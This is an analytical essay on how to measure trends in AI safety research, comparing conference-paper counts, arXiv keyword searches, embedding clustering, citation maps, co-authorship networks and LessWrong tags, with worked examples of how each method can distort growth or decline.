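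The estimates of growth differ as widely as the estimates of level. Between 2022 and 2025, safety's share rose by a third according to Chalkidis and Søgaard, and sixfold according to the forum post. Researchers were already writing a great deal about toxicity, fairness and false information in 2022, so a definition that includes these subjects starts from a high base. A definition centred on highly capable systems starts near zero, because few such systems existed then. Anyone who quotes a growth rate for safety research should therefore state the definition used.

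A third way to apply a definition is to train a classifier on examples that people have labeled. ETO had analysts label articles using successive drafts of its definition until it worked consistently, then used their labels to build the classifier. The definition is still a choice, but people tested it on real articles before the classifier applied it to the rest.

### Who writes the new papers

The forum post's compilers also searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model confirm each match. They found a link to at least one of these in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, and in 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text they could get (16%). They estimate that they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, which is far too few to explain the drop in share.

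Most of the growth comes from people outside the established safety community. That community's output rose about thirtyfold, while papers with no visible link to it went from 4 to about 800. For some topics, the conference count therefore mainly measures how widely other machine learning researchers have taken them up. The count for red-teaming, for example, might not fall at all if a small group of specialists stopped working on it. For a topic that only specialists work on, the departure of a few people could reduce the count to zero.

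### What proceedings leave out

The three conferences in the forum post accept between 20% and 30% of submissions, so the count misses most of the work submitted to them in a given year. Silva also leaves out workshop papers, demonstrations, the "Findings" papers that language conferences publish alongside the main programme, and the tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Excluding the dataset and benchmark tracks probably lowers the figures for evaluations in particular, because papers that introduce new tests for models often belong in those tracks. Both studies omit company reports, forum posts and preprints that no conference has accepted.

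These omissions affect some topics more than others. Conferences favour finished work with measurable results, so a topic in its early stages, or one whose results are mainly arguments, will look smaller at a conference than it is. Of Silva's safety papers, 94% rely on automated metrics. Arb Research acknowledges that its 2025 review mostly captures work on problems already clear enough to write a paper about.

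AI control is the clearest example, with nine papers in the forum post and two in Silva's study. It is an active topic outside the proceedings. *The Guardrail*, a website that collects new safety papers from arXiv daily, has control as one of its ten main categories, alongside RLHF and mechanistic interpretability. Some conference papers on control may also be counted under other headings, because each paper gets only one main topic. For example, a paper on catching a model that is trying to subvert its overseers could reasonably go under monitoring, safeguards or scheming. Counting only accepted papers would make it seem that hardly anyone works on control.

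## arXiv preprints found by keyword and by clustering

Papers often appear on arXiv months before a conference publishes them, and many never go to a conference. A count of preprints may therefore reveal topics that barely appear in conference proceedings, such as AI control. But the relevant preprints are hard to find because arXiv has only broad categories, such as cs.AI for artificial intelligence and cs.CL for language processing. ETO points out that the leading research repositories have no single category for AI safety.

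Having a language model read every preprint would be a large job. *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of research on the limitations of language models, collected 85,645 papers from four arXiv categories for 2024 alone, nearly ten times as many as ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted that year. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* left preprints for future work, apart from an experimental trend line on its website.

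Most researchers have used one of two easier methods. They either search titles and abstracts for chosen phrases, or have a program group papers by wording and then identify each group's topic themselves.

### Choosing the phrases

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, made an early keyword count of the field. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar, three databases of academic publications, for work from 1985 to 2019. Only Google Scholar gave them many preprints. They adjusted each query on Scopus until about 90% of a sample of the results was relevant, then ran it on all three databases. They also printed every query, including these four:

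| Topic | Query |
|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | "adversarial examples" |
| Interpretability | ("interpretable" OR "interpretability") AND "artificial intelligence" |
| Value alignment | ("value alignment" OR "alignment problem") AND "artificial" AND "ethics" |
| Reward hacking | ("reward hacking" OR "wireheading" OR "reward tampering" OR "reward gaming") AND "AI" |

Reward hacking is when a system finds a way to score highly without doing what its designers wanted.

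Juric and colleagues found that safety research had grown strongly since 2015, with interpretability contributing most of the growth and value alignment rising quickly from almost nothing. This result depends heavily on the search queries. The value alignment query requires the word "ethics", so it probably missed a good deal of technical work. The AI ethics query includes "friendly AI", as well as "superintelligence" together with "risk", so it must have picked up some early alignment theory. The interpretability query requires only two common terms. Decision trees and fuzzy systems are among the most frequent keywords in the collection, which suggests that much of the collection was ordinary machine learning.

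The 90% figure covers only the papers a query found, not those it missed. Juric and colleagues also left out some topics, such as verifiability, because they couldn't find a query that gave clean results. Keyword searches can't track a topic that has no distinctive phrase, however many people work on it.

### How the query shapes the curve

The genealogy of AI safety, the forum post from 2026, applies the same method to arXiv for 23 topics. For each topic, its author searches titles and abstracts in selected arXiv categories for any of several synonyms and counts the matches by submission date from 2015 to mid-2026. The categories differ by topic. For example, the search for adversarial robustness includes security and computer vision, and the one for governance includes computers and society.

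The query for interpretability originally included the word "interpretability" on its own, which matched papers from nearly all of machine learning. When the author removed it, the count fell severalfold. The remaining terms cover mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders (which split a model's internal activity into simpler features) and probing (testing whether a simple classifier can read certain information from a model's internals). With these terms, the count rises from 34 papers in 2020 to 657 in 2025.

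The author argues that the shape of the curve matters and the level doesn't. Silva's conference data support this, because interpretability grew 22-fold in them between 2020 and 2025, compared with 19-fold in the genealogy. But both figures may be too high, because the methods behind them may favour recent papers. Sparse autoencoders became popular in interpretability only around 2023, so the narrower query suits recent papers better than older ones, such as studies of which pixels an image classifier relied on. Silva's prompt was written in 2026 and may also favour recent work.

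According to the author, the queries also became wider with each revision of the data, which caused much of the apparent growth. A list of synonyms replaced an exact phrase, and the search then covered both titles and abstracts. The final version applies the same method to all years, so it no longer compares years counted in different ways. A wide query can still distort measured growth because false matches increase as arXiv grows.

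Suppose that a topic has 100 papers in both 2022 and 2024, and that its query also matches 1% of all other AI papers. The four categories that Kostikova and colleagues searched had 52,642 papers in 2022 and 85,645 in 2024, so the number of false matches would rise from about 526 to 856. The total count would rise from 626 to 956, or by 53%, although the topic hadn't grown. If there were no papers on the topic in 2024, the count would still rise by 37%.

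A false-match rate of 1% of all papers is plausible for a vague phrase. The genealogy's author calls "AI control", "dangerous capabilities", "value learning" and "model editing" noisy. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, "control" is one of the most distinctive words in the titles and abstracts, but it comes largely from papers on safe reinforcement learning, a different subject from AI control. The genealogy's search for truthfulness mostly found general language research on factual errors, so the author left those results out of the field's total.

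Even a careful search brings in many papers that don't belong. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) had 172 papers after a search, a first screening and a look through bibliographies, and a second screening removed 87, just over half. Most keyword curves count papers that nobody has screened. The genealogy labels the noise in each topic as low, medium or high, which is a useful warning but doesn't let a reader correct the numbers.

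### Why the topics don't add up

Adding up the paper counts for the 23 topics would overstate the field's total, because many papers would count more than once. Some topics lie inside others. The genealogy has a general alignment topic that covers everything, and it has separate searches for constitutional AI (training a model to follow written principles), which is part of RLHF, and for activation steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity), which is part of interpretability. Even topics that aren't nested share papers. If one query matches 300 papers, another matches 200, and 80 of these match both, adding the counts gives 500 when there are only 420 papers.

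The overlap can also change over time. If authors start to mention more safety terms in each abstract, the sum of the topic counts will rise even if the number of papers stays the same.

The genealogy builds a deduplicated corpus with a single query that joins all the safety phrases with OR, so arXiv returns each matching paper once. The author considers the resulting count the one to trust for the field as a whole.

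| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplicated safety papers | 351 | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 |
| Interpretability papers | 69 | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 |
| Interpretability as a share of safety | 20% | 19% | 14% | 12% | 17% |

The corpus grew nearly elevenfold in four years, or 82% a year. The shares in the last row are rough, because some interpretability papers may not match the combined query. If the shares are about right, interpretability lost share until 2024 and then regained more than half of the loss in one year.

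The genealogy doesn't give safety's share of arXiv as a whole, but Kostikova and colleagues' totals suggest that safety papers made up about 0.8% of AI preprints in 2022, 1.3% in 2023 and 2.6% in 2024. The shares at the three conferences in the forum post on machine learning research were 1.0%, 1.5% and 4.2%. The comparison is rough because the two sets of arXiv categories don't match exactly, but it is somewhat reassuring that two very different methods show safety growing much faster than AI research in general.

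Even without duplicates, the count includes false matches and misses papers that avoid the usual phrases. Part of the elevenfold growth may come from authors who would have done the same work in 2021 without calling it safety.

A curve for a broad topic can also hide changes in its subtopics. Khanbayov and Kurban found that papers on reinforcement learning increased every year, but they warn that not every subtopic was growing, because some were replacing others. They link the latest rise partly to RLHF. The curve for the genealogy's corpus could likewise keep rising for years after researchers had abandoned one of its smaller topics.

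### Old topics with young names

A keyword search can miss early work on a topic, because the topic may be much older than its name. According to the genealogy, terms such as "RLHF" and "scalable oversight" appear on arXiv later than the work they describe. A curve for such a term starts near zero and then rises sharply, even if researchers had already been working on the problem for years.

Agent foundations barely appears in the genealogy's arXiv data before 2024, although researchers had been working on it since about 2013. The author attributes this to the term being young, but it was already in the title of a research agenda published as a book chapter in 2017. More likely, researchers name the specific problem in their papers, such as decision theory or logical induction (a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements), without using the umbrella term. A search for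 "agent foundations" would therefore miss these papers both before and after any decline in the topic.

Conversely, when a topic changes its name, the old phrase falls out of use and its curve drops, as would happen with "reward modelling" if nobody added "RLHF" to the query. Clustering can avoid this problem because it doesn't require specifying the name in advance. Xue and colleagues clustered conference papers with help from a language model, and one of the resulting topics, "preference alignment", had more than 200 papers a year by 2025. Others would probably call much of this work RLHF.

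### Grouping papers by their wording

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) were the first to try this on a large collection of alignment research. They gathered many kinds of documents, including books, newsletters and interview transcripts, but analysed only the two largest sources, 707 arXiv papers and 2,138 Alignment Forum posts.

1. A language model called SPECTER turned the title and abstract of each document into a list of 768 numbers, known as an embedding. Documents with similar content get similar numbers. Forum posts often have no abstract, so the first few paragraphs took its place.
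2. A program called UMAP reduced the 768 numbers to two, so that each document became a point on a map.
3. A standard method called k-means divided the documents into k clusters. It places k centres among the documents, assigns each document to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its documents, and repeats this until the clusters stop changing.

If xᵢ is the embedding of document i and μᵢ is the centre of its cluster, k-means tries to make this sum as small as possible:

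Σ ‖xᵢ − μᵢ‖²

Adding more clusters can always make the sum smaller, so the sum alone can't be used to choose the number of clusters. Kirchner and colleagues tried several numbers and chose five, at about the point where adding more stopped reducing the sum much. They then looked at each cluster's most productive authors and its content, and named the cluster.

| Cluster | What it covers | Documents | Share by the five most productive authors |
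|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning | 567 | 29% |
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork | 988 | 45% |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | 13% |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | 383 | 18% |
| Value alignment | Learning and respecting human preferences | 670 | 25% |

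The cluster sizes add up to more than the 2,845 documents in the two sources, so they are better read as proportions. The shares in the last column are upper limits, because a document by two of the five authors counts twice.

The earliest work was mostly in the foundations cluster, and the other clusters grew later. Foundations was still the largest in 2022, but it depended on few people. Stuart Armstrong alone wrote or co-wrote 154 of its documents. If he and the other four leading authors had stopped writing, the number of foundations documents could have fallen by nearly half, whereas losing the top five authors in tool alignment would hardly have changed that cluster's total.

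Most documents in the clusters on foundations, governance and value alignment came from the Alignment Forum, while most of those on agent and tool alignment came from arXiv. This difference in source may have affected the clustering, because forum posts differ from academic abstracts in style as well as subject.

Kirchner and colleagues warn that the number of clusters is partly subjective, and that documents with similar wording may belong to different research agendas. Using six clusters instead of five might have split one topic in two and made it seem to shrink.

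### A decline that came from the collection

Kirchner and colleagues' first plot of their arXiv papers by year showed a sharp fall after 2019, while the number of posts on the Alignment Forum kept rising steeply. These trends alone do not show that alignment researchers were giving up formal papers for forum posts, or that academics were losing interest.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected their own data. Instead of searching arXiv, they had started from a bibliography that other people compiled in 2020 and extended it by hand with two more reading lists, papers from a newsletter, and papers they knew of. Much of this material dated from 2020 or earlier, and nobody had updated it. They had also been cautious about adding newer papers, to limit the number of irrelevant ones. The collection therefore had good coverage up to about the time of the original bibliography and poor coverage afterwards,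 and the curve fell because the list-makers had stopped adding papers.

Kirchner and colleagues trained a classifier to find the missing papers, using the 707 alignment papers as positive examples and 1,679 other papers that these had cited as negative examples. The classifier gives each paper a score between 0% and 100% based on its embedding. They ran it on every paper in arXiv's cs.AI category and kept those that scored above 75%. They chose this cutoff by looking at the distribution of scores and reading some of the papers. This added 4,621 papers, more than six times the original number. With these included, the curve for arXiv rose about as fast as the one for the forum.

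There is strong evidence that the decline was false, because its known cause is enough to explain it. The rise that replaced it is less certain. The classifier's AUC was 0.75, which means it would score a random alignment paper above a random negative example 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It correctly rejected papers on quantum physics, but these are easy to distinguish from alignment papers.

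The negative examples were older on average than the positive ones, because a paper is nearly always older than the papers that cite it. The classifier could therefore have learned partly to recognise recent vocabulary, so it would label more papers as "alignment" in later years whatever their topic. The cs.AI category was also growing, which would raise the number of false matches. Plotting the share of cs.AI papers above the cutoff and reading a sample from each year would have helped to separate these effects from real growth. Other counts support a rise, though perhaps a gentler one. The genealogy's corpus, for example, grew by 22% between 2021 and 2022.

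The missing papers probably also distorted the balance between clusters. Since most agent and tool alignment work appeared on arXiv, the original data would be missing more papers from these clusters after 2019 than from foundations, and would therefore overstate the share of foundations in recent years. Kirchner and colleagues checked that adding the new papers left the map of clusters largely intact, but this doesn't show that each cluster's share over time stayed the same.

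A search limited to cs.AI would be a poor choice today. Of the arXiv papers on language model limitations that Kostikova and colleagues found, 58.7% were in cs.CL and only 8.7% in cs.AI.

### The same problem in reverse

A newer collection also grows from a starting list, but its bias is towards recent years. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 papers, some from existing lists and some found by Anthropic's model Claude. It then collected about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these, and Claude judged about 3,000 of the 8,000 to be on safety. The database later grew to nearly 4,000 papers.

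A paper from 2020 could cite only those of the 350 starting papers that already existed, so few early papers would cite three of them. The author acknowledges that the database covers 2020 and 2021 thinly. The first version also had nothing from Distill, an online journal that published some of the earliest work on mechanistic interpretability. A yearly count from this database would therefore exaggerate the growth of safety research, and of interpretability in particular. A topic whose researchers rarely cite the starting papers might not appear.

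The genealogy's query found 7,672 papers from 2021 to 2025, nearly twice as many as the citation-based database contains. The keyword search probably includes papers that Claude would reject, and the citation method probably misses real alignment papers. Reading a few hundred papers that appear in only one of the two sets would show which problem accounts for more of the difference.

### One set of papers, two clusterings

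Kostikova and colleagues made the best test so far of how much a trend depends on the clustering method. They started with 227,257 arXiv papers from January 2022 to March 2025 and kept the 55,475 that contained at least one of 90 keywords. A language model then rated how much each abstract discussed the limitations of language models. That left 12,261 papers, which they sorted into topics in two ways:

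- HDBSCAN looks for dense groups of similar embeddings and puts each paper into one group at most.
- LLooM has a language model propose topics, then asks it about every paper and topic in turn, so a paper can belong to several.

One of the topics LLooM produced was "Alignment Limitations", which covers the difficulty of making models follow human values or safety rules. It rose to about 18% of the limitation papers by early 2025, and the upward trend was statistically significant. HDBSCAN, applied to the same papers, produced no separate alignment topic and left alignment grouped with neighbouring subjects.

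Of the eight other topics that had a counterpart in both methods, six moved in the same direction, including research on security risks, which rose. The methods disagreed on the other two. Research on long inputs fell significantly according to HDBSCAN but stayed flat according to LLooM, and the reverse was true for research on social bias. Either method alone would therefore have supported a confident claim of decline that the other method did not support.

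The two methods disagree because they group papers differently. For each topic, Kostikova and colleagues found the closest match in the other method and divided the number of papers the two topics shared by the number in either. On arXiv this averaged between 0.20 and 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match. Large topics such as reasoning and security matched better, while small ones were often absorbed into broader ones. Most alignment topics are small, so their curves are likely to be among the least stable.

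### What to ask of a curve

Anyone who publishes a graph of preprint counts for a topic should give the complete query, including the fields and categories searched and the date of the search. The genealogy does this well by giving each count a link that reruns the search. A clustering should come with the list of documents, the number of clusters and the papers assigned to each.

The curve also needs a noise rate, the share of matching papers that aren't on the topic. Reading 100 abstracts is enough for a useful estimate. If 90 are relevant, the Wilson interval for the true share of relevant papers is about 83% to 94%. The first and last years need separate samples because the noise rate may change. If 90% of the genealogy's interpretability papers from 2021 were relevant but only 60% of those from 2025, the real growth would be about sixfold instead of nearly tenfold.

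When a curve falls, missing papers are a greater danger than irrelevant ones, and noise rates don't reveal them. To check for them, a researcher can take old and new papers that specialists agree are on the topic and see how many of each the query finds. If it finds most of the old ones but few of the new, the topic's name has probably changed.

Finally, someone should repeat the count using other names for the topic. To check a claimed boom, they should add the names people used before the current one, and to check a claimed decline, the names that may have replaced it. If the trend changes direction, the original curve is evidence of a change in vocabulary and does not show whether people still work on the topic.

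## Citations and co-authorship

Name changes are less of a problem for citations, because authors who rename a topic usually still cite the earlier work on it. Citations can also show whether other researchers still use a topic's results after new papers on it become rare, which a count of the topic's own papers can't show. The most direct measure is the number of citations the topic's papers receive in a year, divided by all the references researchers make that year. Citations from people who never worked on the topic are worth counting separately, since they can't come from a small group citing itself.

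Studies of alignment research have mostly used citations and co-authorship to sort papers into topics and to find which communities are in contact, rather than to measure how topics rise and decline.

### How citation clustering works

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which runs ETO, publishes a Map of Science that divides the world's research articles into nearly 92,000 clusters. ETO's *Documentation* for the clusters describes the procedure:

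1. Link every two articles where one cites the other. Since December 2025, ETO has also linked articles with similar titles and abstracts. According to ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science*, citations alone sometimes grouped articles on wildly different subjects.
2. Set aside articles that are too new or have too few links. To stay, an article must be over four years old and cite at least ten others, or be over 1,000 days old, cite at least one and have at least one citation itself.
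3. Run the Leiden algorithm, which tries many random groupings and keeps the one with the highest modularity (explained below).
4. Do this five times, drop any link whose two articles ended up together in fewer than three of the runs, and run the algorithm again.
5. Break up clusters with fewer than 50 articles. Add their articles, and those set aside in step 2, to the clusters they have the strongest links with.

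Modularity measures how many more links fall inside clusters than chance would produce. If m is the number of links, L the number inside a cluster and d the number of link ends at its articles, then

Q = Σ [L/m − (d/2m)²]

where the sum runs over all clusters. Suppose that two groups of papers have 10 links inside each and 2 between them. Treating them as two clusters gives Q = 2 × (10/22 − (22/44)²) ≈ 0.41, and treating them as one gives 0.

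ETO last rebuilt the clusters in summer 2025, so only articles from before about autumn 2022 influenced their boundaries. ETO assigns newer articles to the existing cluster they cite most. This works well for a renamed topic, because its new papers are still grouped with the earlier ones. But a topic as young as AI control can't have its own cluster yet, so its papers add to the apparent growth of older topics.

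### Three topics up to 2021

Toner and Acharya (2022) used an early version of the map, which relied on citations alone, in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. They found 42 clusters in which at least half of the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained one of their keywords. They kept 13 of these after reading titles, then narrowed them to 8 after reading random samples of abstracts. Those 8 clusters contained 15,197 papers. The low 5% threshold let them include papers that never use the keywords.

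| Topic | Clusters | Papers | Relevant papers, by cluster | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79–96% | Almost no papers before 2014, very fast growth from about 2017 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79–86% | Fast growth in the late 2010s |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62–81% | Steady output in the early 2010s, then moderate growth |

One cluster, almost entirely on adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail), contained 72% of the robustness papers. The relevance figures for reward learning are doubtful, because the main text gives 81% for a cluster and an appendix gives 56% for the same one. Together, the eight clusters contained about 0.8% of the papers in AI clusters.

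Reward learning means having a system learn its goal from people. Toner and Acharya thought it an awkward fit for safety because most of the papers came from robotics and many aimed only to make robots more responsive to their users. It also grew less dramatically than the other two topics. Within a few years, however, developers were using RLHF, a form of reward learning, to train most chatbots. Toner and Acharya had warned that some reward learning papers might be in general reinforcement learning clusters, and later RLHF papers probably joined clusters on language models. Anyone tracking only the three robotics clusters would therefore have missed the topic's biggest rise.

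Nobody can extend these curves by looking up the same clusters today, because the clusters have changed. CSET rebuilt the map before Toner and Acharya published, so they listed the closest new match for each original cluster. ETO warns that the December 2025 clusters don't correspond one-to-one to the previous ones either.

### Safety research since 2019

ETO uses its classifier instead of clusters for its overall figures on safety research. Its definition of safety research includes robustness, explainability, reward specification, alignment with human values, bias, monitoring, testing and some work on governance. It excludes research agendas and most work on privacy. Papers that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for future research are less likely to count, so the definition fits conceptual alignment research poorly.

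The first two rows below come from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* and *Still a drop in the bucket*. The totals in the third row are estimates calculated from ETO's figures for American and Chinese authors.

| Period | Safety articles | Share of AI research | Growth over the period | Articles with US authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 30,000 | 2% | 315% | 40% |
| 2018–2023 | 45,000 | 2% | 312% | 30% |
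| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | about 3% | – | 21% |

Differences between the rows are poor evidence of a trend. The second row implies about 13,500 articles with American authors, but the latest figure is 11,829. American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised it. The number probably fell because ETO had revised its data on authors' affiliations, a change ETO mentions in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

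Comparisons within one edition are safer. According to ETO, safety articles grew by 66% in the United States and 365% in China from 2019 to 2024, while AI articles as a whole grew by 35% and 119%. Safety's share of AI research therefore rose by about a quarter in the United States and doubled in China. These increases are far smaller than the forty-fold rise in safety papers at the three conferences in the forum post, mainly because ETO's definition is much wider.

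The classifier may exaggerate even this growth. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the underlying corpus, the rules that labelled its training examples relied partly on publication year, so it may have learned to favour recent articles. Nobody has published its accuracy on the full corpus. On test articles, it found 80% of those on safety, and 73% of the articles it picked were correct. ETO's scores imply that nearly a third of the test articles were on safety and that the classifier wrongly picked about 13% of the rest. At that rate, it would have produced some 230,000 false matches among all AI articles, four times the number it actually labelled as safety, so its rate of false matches on ordinary AI articles must be lower.

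Safety articles get more citations than average. Those with American authors have an average of 48, compared with 34 for all AI articles with American authors. But a few famous papers account for much of this. The roughly 14% of American safety articles that are among the most-cited tenth worldwide have 68% of the citations. According to the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a catalogue of research on the safety of transformative AI, papers on the edge of the field can dominate such rankings because they have wider audiences, and citations at best measure how much discussion a paper gets.

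### Who writes with whom

Co-authorship is stronger evidence of contact between researchers than citation, since people can cite a paper without knowing its authors or reading it closely. Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to measure the separation between AI safety and AI ethics in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, though their labels differ a good deal from Silva's.

Researchers scored each paper by how many of its matching keywords were safety terms rather than ethics terms, and each author by the combined score of their papers. They then linked authors who had written together, leaving out the 78% with only one paper in the collection. Of these links, 83.1% joined two safety authors or two ethics authors. With two groups of similar size, random pairing would give about 50%.

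This figure is harder to interpret because some people work on both safety and ethics. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had used both kinds of terms. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links are within their own group. For every link between the groups, there are then 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 links within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. Together these make up 4.92 of every 5.92 links, or exactly 83.1%, so the figure cannot include links to a separate mixed group. Roytburg and Miller must have either assigned the mixed authors to one side or left them out. If they left them out, the result covers less than half of the network and excludes the people most likely to connect the two fields.

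The evidence that the connections between safety and ethics are fragile is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields, but randomly shuffling the labels still gives 53%. Most research networks depend on a few prolific people, whatever the topics.

Co-authorship doesn't show who reads whom, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge. *How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examines citations directly in three other communities: language processing, machine learning and computer vision. In 2022–2024, papers in each community cited work from their own community about twice as often as they would have if citations were drawn at random from the collection. Language papers and vision papers cited each other at most about a tenth as often as random citation would predict.

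If safety and ethics are similar, a topic's citations come mainly from its own community and depend on how many people work in it. Suppose that this community publishes 200 papers a year and 10% of them cite the topic's main result, while a separate community publishes 800 and 1% of them cite it. The result gets 28 citations a year. If the topic's own community shrinks by half, the result gets 18, a fall of 36%, although the remaining researchers use it as often as before.

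Separation between fields can also hide the fact that they are working on the same problem. Roytburg and Miller point out that transparency in AI ethics and interpretability in AI safety both deal with models that people can't understand. If each field cites only its own papers, a clustering algorithm will probably produce two topics. One could then die out while research on the problem continued in the other.

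### Why one paper draws on another

An ordinary citation count treats a paper that builds on a result and a paper that rejects it as equal. Muntakim and colleagues tried to separate them in a collection of 32,559 papers from 2015 to 2024. They defined six relations between papers:

- One paper makes a development in the other possible.
- One addresses a limitation that the other admits.
- One carries out future work that the other proposed.
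- One disputes the other.
- One directly extends the other.
- One updates the other's content years later.

For the first four relations, a program looks for sentences with typical phrases, such as those used to admit a limitation. A language model checks that the surrounding text supports the sentence, and the program then connects the paper to others with similar content. The last two relations depend only on how similar the abstracts are and how many years separate them.

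The result is 573,126 typed links, but many aren't citations. Muntakim and colleagues could get reference lists for two-thirds of the papers and found 138,049 citations within the collection. Even if the remaining papers cite at the same rate, well over half of the typed links must connect papers that don't cite each other. Three people checked 300 links and judged 80% correct. Accuracy was lowest for disputes, at 63%, because authors often write "unlike" or "in contrast to" when they are only describing a different method. Disputes would be the most useful type for detecting lower esteem, but they make up 1.5% of the links.

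Muntakim and colleagues also calculate an emergence ratio for each topic, which uses papers and not citations:

emergence ratio = papers in 2022–2024 / papers in 2019–2021

The topics with the lowest ratios were classical inference (0.51), fairness theory (0.58), offline reinforcement learning (learning from stored data, 0.65), the training of very deep networks (0.85) and learning on graphs (0.88). Diffusion models in computer vision (2.70) and language models (2.39) had the highest ratios.

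According to Muntakim and colleagues, the first group is declining in absolute numbers. This is doubtful because they aimed to sample about 1,500 papers per community per year, regardless of how many were published. The ratio is therefore closer to a change in share than a change in the number of papers. Offline reinforcement learning would have gained papers despite its ratio of 0.65 if the source had published over 54% more papers in the second period. This is quite possible, since Silva's ten conferences nearly tripled in size between 2020 and 2025. All five topics also come from the machine learning part of the collection, which includes only NeurIPS, so some of the work may have moved to other conferences. None of the five is an alignment topic, and the categories are too broad to show one.

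### Why citation curves dip at the end

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and mid-2024. Citation counts rose until 2020 and then fell. Li and colleagues suggest that the pandemic may have disrupted the exchange of research, or that papers published after 2020 may not have had time to collect citations.

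The second explanation is much more convincing. The number of papers kept growing through the pandemic and peaked in 2023, and a disruption would have held back citations to older papers too. The delay alone can also produce a steep fall. Suppose a topic has 100 new papers every year, and each gets five citations every year after it appears.

| Year of publication | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
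|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations by the end of 2025 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Citations in the first two years | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | too early |

The total falls by 80% although nothing about the topic has changed. Counting only citations from a fixed period after publication removes this false decline, but it means waiting two years for a result.

The same delay can make citations seem to speed up. Li and colleagues measure speed by how many days a paper takes to reach 25 citations, and include only papers that have done so. A paper from 2015 can take eight years and still be included, but one from 2023 must reach 25 citations almost immediately. Part of the acceleration they report is therefore probably not real.

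Average citation counts can also mislead, because newer articles have had less time to be cited. In ETO's first two editions, the average for safety articles fell from 33 citations to 28, while the average for AI articles stayed at 16. Safety research was growing faster, so a larger share of its articles were new, and readers could easily have mistaken the drop for a loss of interest.

### Ideas that people no longer cite

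Citations can also fall because an idea has succeeded. An idea can become so familiar that people use it without citing its source, which the sociologist Robert K. Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". If 200 papers use an idea and 80% cite the source, the source gets 160 citations. If 1,000 papers use it later and only 10% cite the source, citations fall to 100 even though use has grown fivefold.

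A developer who uses RLHF to train a chatbot may cite a recent company report, or nothing at all, instead of the papers that introduced it. Before an idea is familiar enough to go uncited, researchers often cite a survey or textbook in place of the original papers. The most-cited work in Toner and Acharya's reward learning clusters, for example, was a 2009 survey of how robots learn from demonstrations.

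A researcher can search the full text of papers for an idea's name and check what fraction of the papers that mention it cite the original source. If mentions rise while that fraction falls, the idea has probably become common knowledge. If mentions fall too, people may have lost interest or may be using the idea under another name.

### Forum posts

Citation indexes cover forum posts poorly. ETO's corpus combines five sources (The Lens, arXiv, Papers with Code, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex), which collect papers and similar publications. An index of papers has no entries for posts, so it can't link citations to them, and it doesn't record the posts' own references. For example, it would miss Roytburg and Miller's citation of an Alignment Forum post on two kinds of misalignment.

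This also affects clustering, because a paper that mostly cites posts has few recorded links. ETO's procedure may set such a paper aside at first and later add it to a cluster on another subject. The loss is greatest for topics that developed on forums. For example, a citation curve for alignment foundations would leave out most of the documents that Kirchner and colleagues found on that topic.

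## Posts and tags on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Citation indexes miss most forum posts, so anyone who wants to follow a topic on a forum has to count posts. On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, posts can be counted by their topic labels, called tags, but how reliable the count is depends on who applied the tags and when.

### One database, two sites

LessWrong started in 2009 as a site about rational thinking. Its team opened a trial version of the Alignment Forum on 10 July 2018 and launched the full site on 29 October, according to the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* page. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share a database, and everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, so adding their post counts would count Alignment Forum posts twice.

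The Alignment Forum is much harder to get into than LessWrong. When a non-member submits a post, it appears on LessWrong immediately, and the Alignment Forum promises to decide within three days whether to accept it too. An administrator said in a reply to *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* that the team rejects nearly all membership applications and prefers to invite people. The number of posts on the Alignment Forum therefore depends partly on invitations. If a topic's established researchers stopped posting and newcomers took over, the topic could shrink on the Alignment Forum while growing on LessWrong.

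### How a post gets its tags

LessWrong introduced its current tags in 2020, when it already had more than ten years of posts. On 28 July, the team posted *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread* to ask volunteers to tag the archive. The volunteers finished the first stage in under four weeks. *Tagging Progress at 100%* announced that every post with more than 25 karma (a score based on readers' votes) had at least one tag. LessWrong counted 15,440 tags on 8,022 posts, or about 1.9 per post.

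Any user can add a tag to any post. Other users vote on whether the tag is relevant, and votes from users with more karma count for more. The post keeps the tag as long as the vote total is above zero, though LessWrong's staff can overrule the result. According to LessWrong's *Tagging FAQ*, users needn't tag a poor post just because it discusses a topic, and should almost never tag event announcements. Tags are meant to work as reading lists, so fewer posts have a given tag than discuss its topic.

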